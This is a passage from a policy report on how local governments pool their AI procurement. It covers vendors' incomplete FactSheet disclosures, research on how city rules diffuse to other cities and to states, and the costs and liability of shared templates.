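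The coalition wanted vendors to fill in 200 forms by March 2025, but its slides from that August put the count at more than 50 (GovAI Coalition, 2025). According to the same slides, members had submitted over 100 contracts for other governments to reuse and had written an unspecified number of AI policies based on the templates. Membership figures are weak evidence of influence, since an agency can join without changing how it buys anything.

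### What vendors disclose about themselves

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the FactSheet. The study is based on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and on an analysis of 39 FactSheets that companies had completed by October 2025. All 39 used the 23-prompt FactSheet for AI systems. The study did not examine the coalition's separate FactSheet for service providers, such as consultants who use AI in their work, or its Vendor Agreement.

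Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific information), using a scale from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit. Vendors did best at describing what their product was for, where 16 of the 39 earned the top score. They did much worse on the data they had used to train it:

| Score | What the company disclosed about training data | Example | FactSheets |
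|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Images "collected with proprietary methods" | 22 |
| 2 | The type of data | A residents' chatbot trained on public government web pages | 10 |
| 3 | The data and the method | A writing tool trained on a random, anonymized sample of text from its free users | 7 |

The reporting on performance was as bad. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Other companies gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, or substituted a marketing figure, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. No company had tested its system on a public dataset, so a city could not compare products.

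The companies had reasons for holding back. Several saw the form as advertising, which is understandable because the coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and a FactSheet may be the first thing a customer reads about a product. Others feared that anything they told a government would become public through freedom-of-information requests and that competitors could read it. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said. Some could not answer because they build on another company's model and do not know what data went into it.

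The findings probably make vendors as a whole look more open than they are, because the companies studied had chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes disclosure, and those that avoid it may reveal less. The scores also measure how much information an answer contained, not whether it was true. The study has no comparison group of cities that bought without the FactSheet, so it cannot show whether the form got vendors to disclose more than they otherwise would have. The researchers volunteered in the coalition while they studied it, which gave them access to companies that seldom talk to academics. They still reported that its best-known form works poorly for judging quality.

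Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation. For example, if a vendor claims to control bias through "mandatory human review," the buyer can ask who reviews what. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on vendors' answers alone, and suggest independent audits, pilots and shared accounts of past purchases as additional checks.

This weakens the case for pooling as the coalition has practiced it so far. Its members have shared the work of asking questions, but its reviewers mainly check that a FactSheet is complete, so each agency still has to judge the answers. Agencies that cannot do that gain little. Emily Royall, who ran San Antonio's pilots and now co-chairs the coalition's procurement committee, proposes a remedy in Planning Magazine's *The Powerful Tool Behind Your AI Buying Decisions*. Road contracts set a minimum condition for the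 pavement, and she wants cities to agree on similar minimums for AI before anyone signs a contract. For example, they might decide that software checking building permits may wrongly reject no more than 2% of valid applications, and pay one laboratory to test every product against that figure.

### Do local rules spread?

Local bodies can also influence each other and their states without a formal alliance. Political scientists call this policy diffusion, and the most careful research on it in cities is about smoking policy.

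In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden followed the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. They examined three kinds of rules: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits in restaurants, and restrictions on young people's access to cigarettes. For each year, they looked at which cities without a rule adopted one and what might have prompted them. They found evidence of four processes:

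| Process | What it meant for smoking rules | What it might mean for AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A city was more likely to act when many others in its state had the rule | A district studies how others' chatbot rules worked |
| Economic competition | A city worried that smokers would eat in the next town | A city worries that employers will avoid its rules on hiring software |
| Imitation | A city copied the nearest larger city | Small districts copy a big one's ban |
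| Coercion | State law discouraged or displaced city action | Texas overrides local AI rules |

Imitation faded faster than the other processes. Larger cities were better at learning from others and less likely to copy a neighbor or worry about losing business to one. The early ChatGPT bans look like imitation, but districts might have acted alike without copying anyone because they read the same alarming news in the same few weeks. Shipan and Volden had 25 years of data to separate such explanations, but AI rules have existed for about four years.

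Learning is the most valuable of the four and probably the hardest to transfer to AI. A council member could visit the next town and see that its restaurants were smoke-free and still full, but a visit wouldn't show whether a chatbot rule had improved students' writing. Fear of losing business should matter little for rules on a district's own classrooms and more for rules on private employers. The smoking study also covered large cities with general lawmaking powers, so it is a poor guide to a rural school board.

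*Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), an earlier article by Shipan and Volden, tested whether city laws make a state law more or less likely. City laws could have a snowball effect, because they show legislators that a rule is workable and popular. They could also have a pressure valve effect, because campaigners who have already won in the biggest cities have less reason to push the state. The article found that city laws tended to encourage state laws where legislators were well paid and well staffed and health groups were strong, and to reduce the pressure for them where legislatures were part-time.

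If AI follows the same pattern, a cautious district in a state with a full-time legislature and an active parents' movement is more likely to see its rule become state law. Connecticut borrowed from New York City's hiring law, but this fits that pattern only loosely, because the rule crossed a state line and lost its compulsory audit. One example cannot establish a pattern, and a state law may weaken local rules. Tobacco companies found fifty legislatures easier to lobby than thousands of councils, and they supported state laws that barred cities from going further. Joint action by local bodies can therefore lead a state to help them or to take away their powers.

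### What joint action costs

Agencies that copy a template copy its mistakes along with its strengths. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* repeats much of the coalition's form almost word for word, and DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* also has a fact sheet for outside vendors' systems. Vendors benefit because they can reuse their answers. But one of the main worries of the officials Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed was whether a company would train its AI on the customer's data. The version of the form the researchers cite has no direct question about this, so an agency that adopts it unchanged may never ask.

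A uniform contract can also demand more than a seller can provide. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic terms can prolong negotiations or end them. A small firm that builds on another company's model may have no way to supply evidence about that model's bias. If a town insists on every clause in the template, it could lose the small firm and be left with a large one that refuses to negotiate.

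Large members tend to run joint bodies because they have the staff to do the work. Volunteers produced the coalition's first templates in four months, putting in hundreds of hours on top of their normal jobs, with help from a team of five in San José. The smallest city on the coalition's board is Bellevue, Washington, with about 150,000 people. Only two of the ten officials Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worked for jurisdictions with fewer than 300,000 people. A rural town may therefore get documents designed for a city with a privacy office.

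In April 2026 San José's council voted to turn the GovAI Coalition into an independent nonprofit. San José Spotlight reported that the Packard Foundation is paying $150,000 for the change, and that other foundations had been reluctant to give while the coalition was a government project. Board members will serve as individuals, with no seats reserved for any city, according to ArcaMax. This should reduce San José's dominance, but the coalition will depend more on donors, and voters in member cities will have no representative to hold to account. Vendors are a smaller concern because, although they can join, the coalition's membership rules exclude them from activities that involve procurement.

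Responsibility is the hardest thing for local institutions to share. KL negotiated for Denmark's municipalities and wrote the settings they were to use, but the regulator criticized the municipalities in 2026. A municipality could apply every setting correctly and still be liable if KL had got one wrong. Iceland's regulator investigated the use of Google's school software in the country's five largest municipalities and fined one of them, Kópavogur, €19,907, according to EDPB's *Icelandic SA*. An American school district that countersigns another district's privacy terms still has to answer for its own students' records under FERPA.
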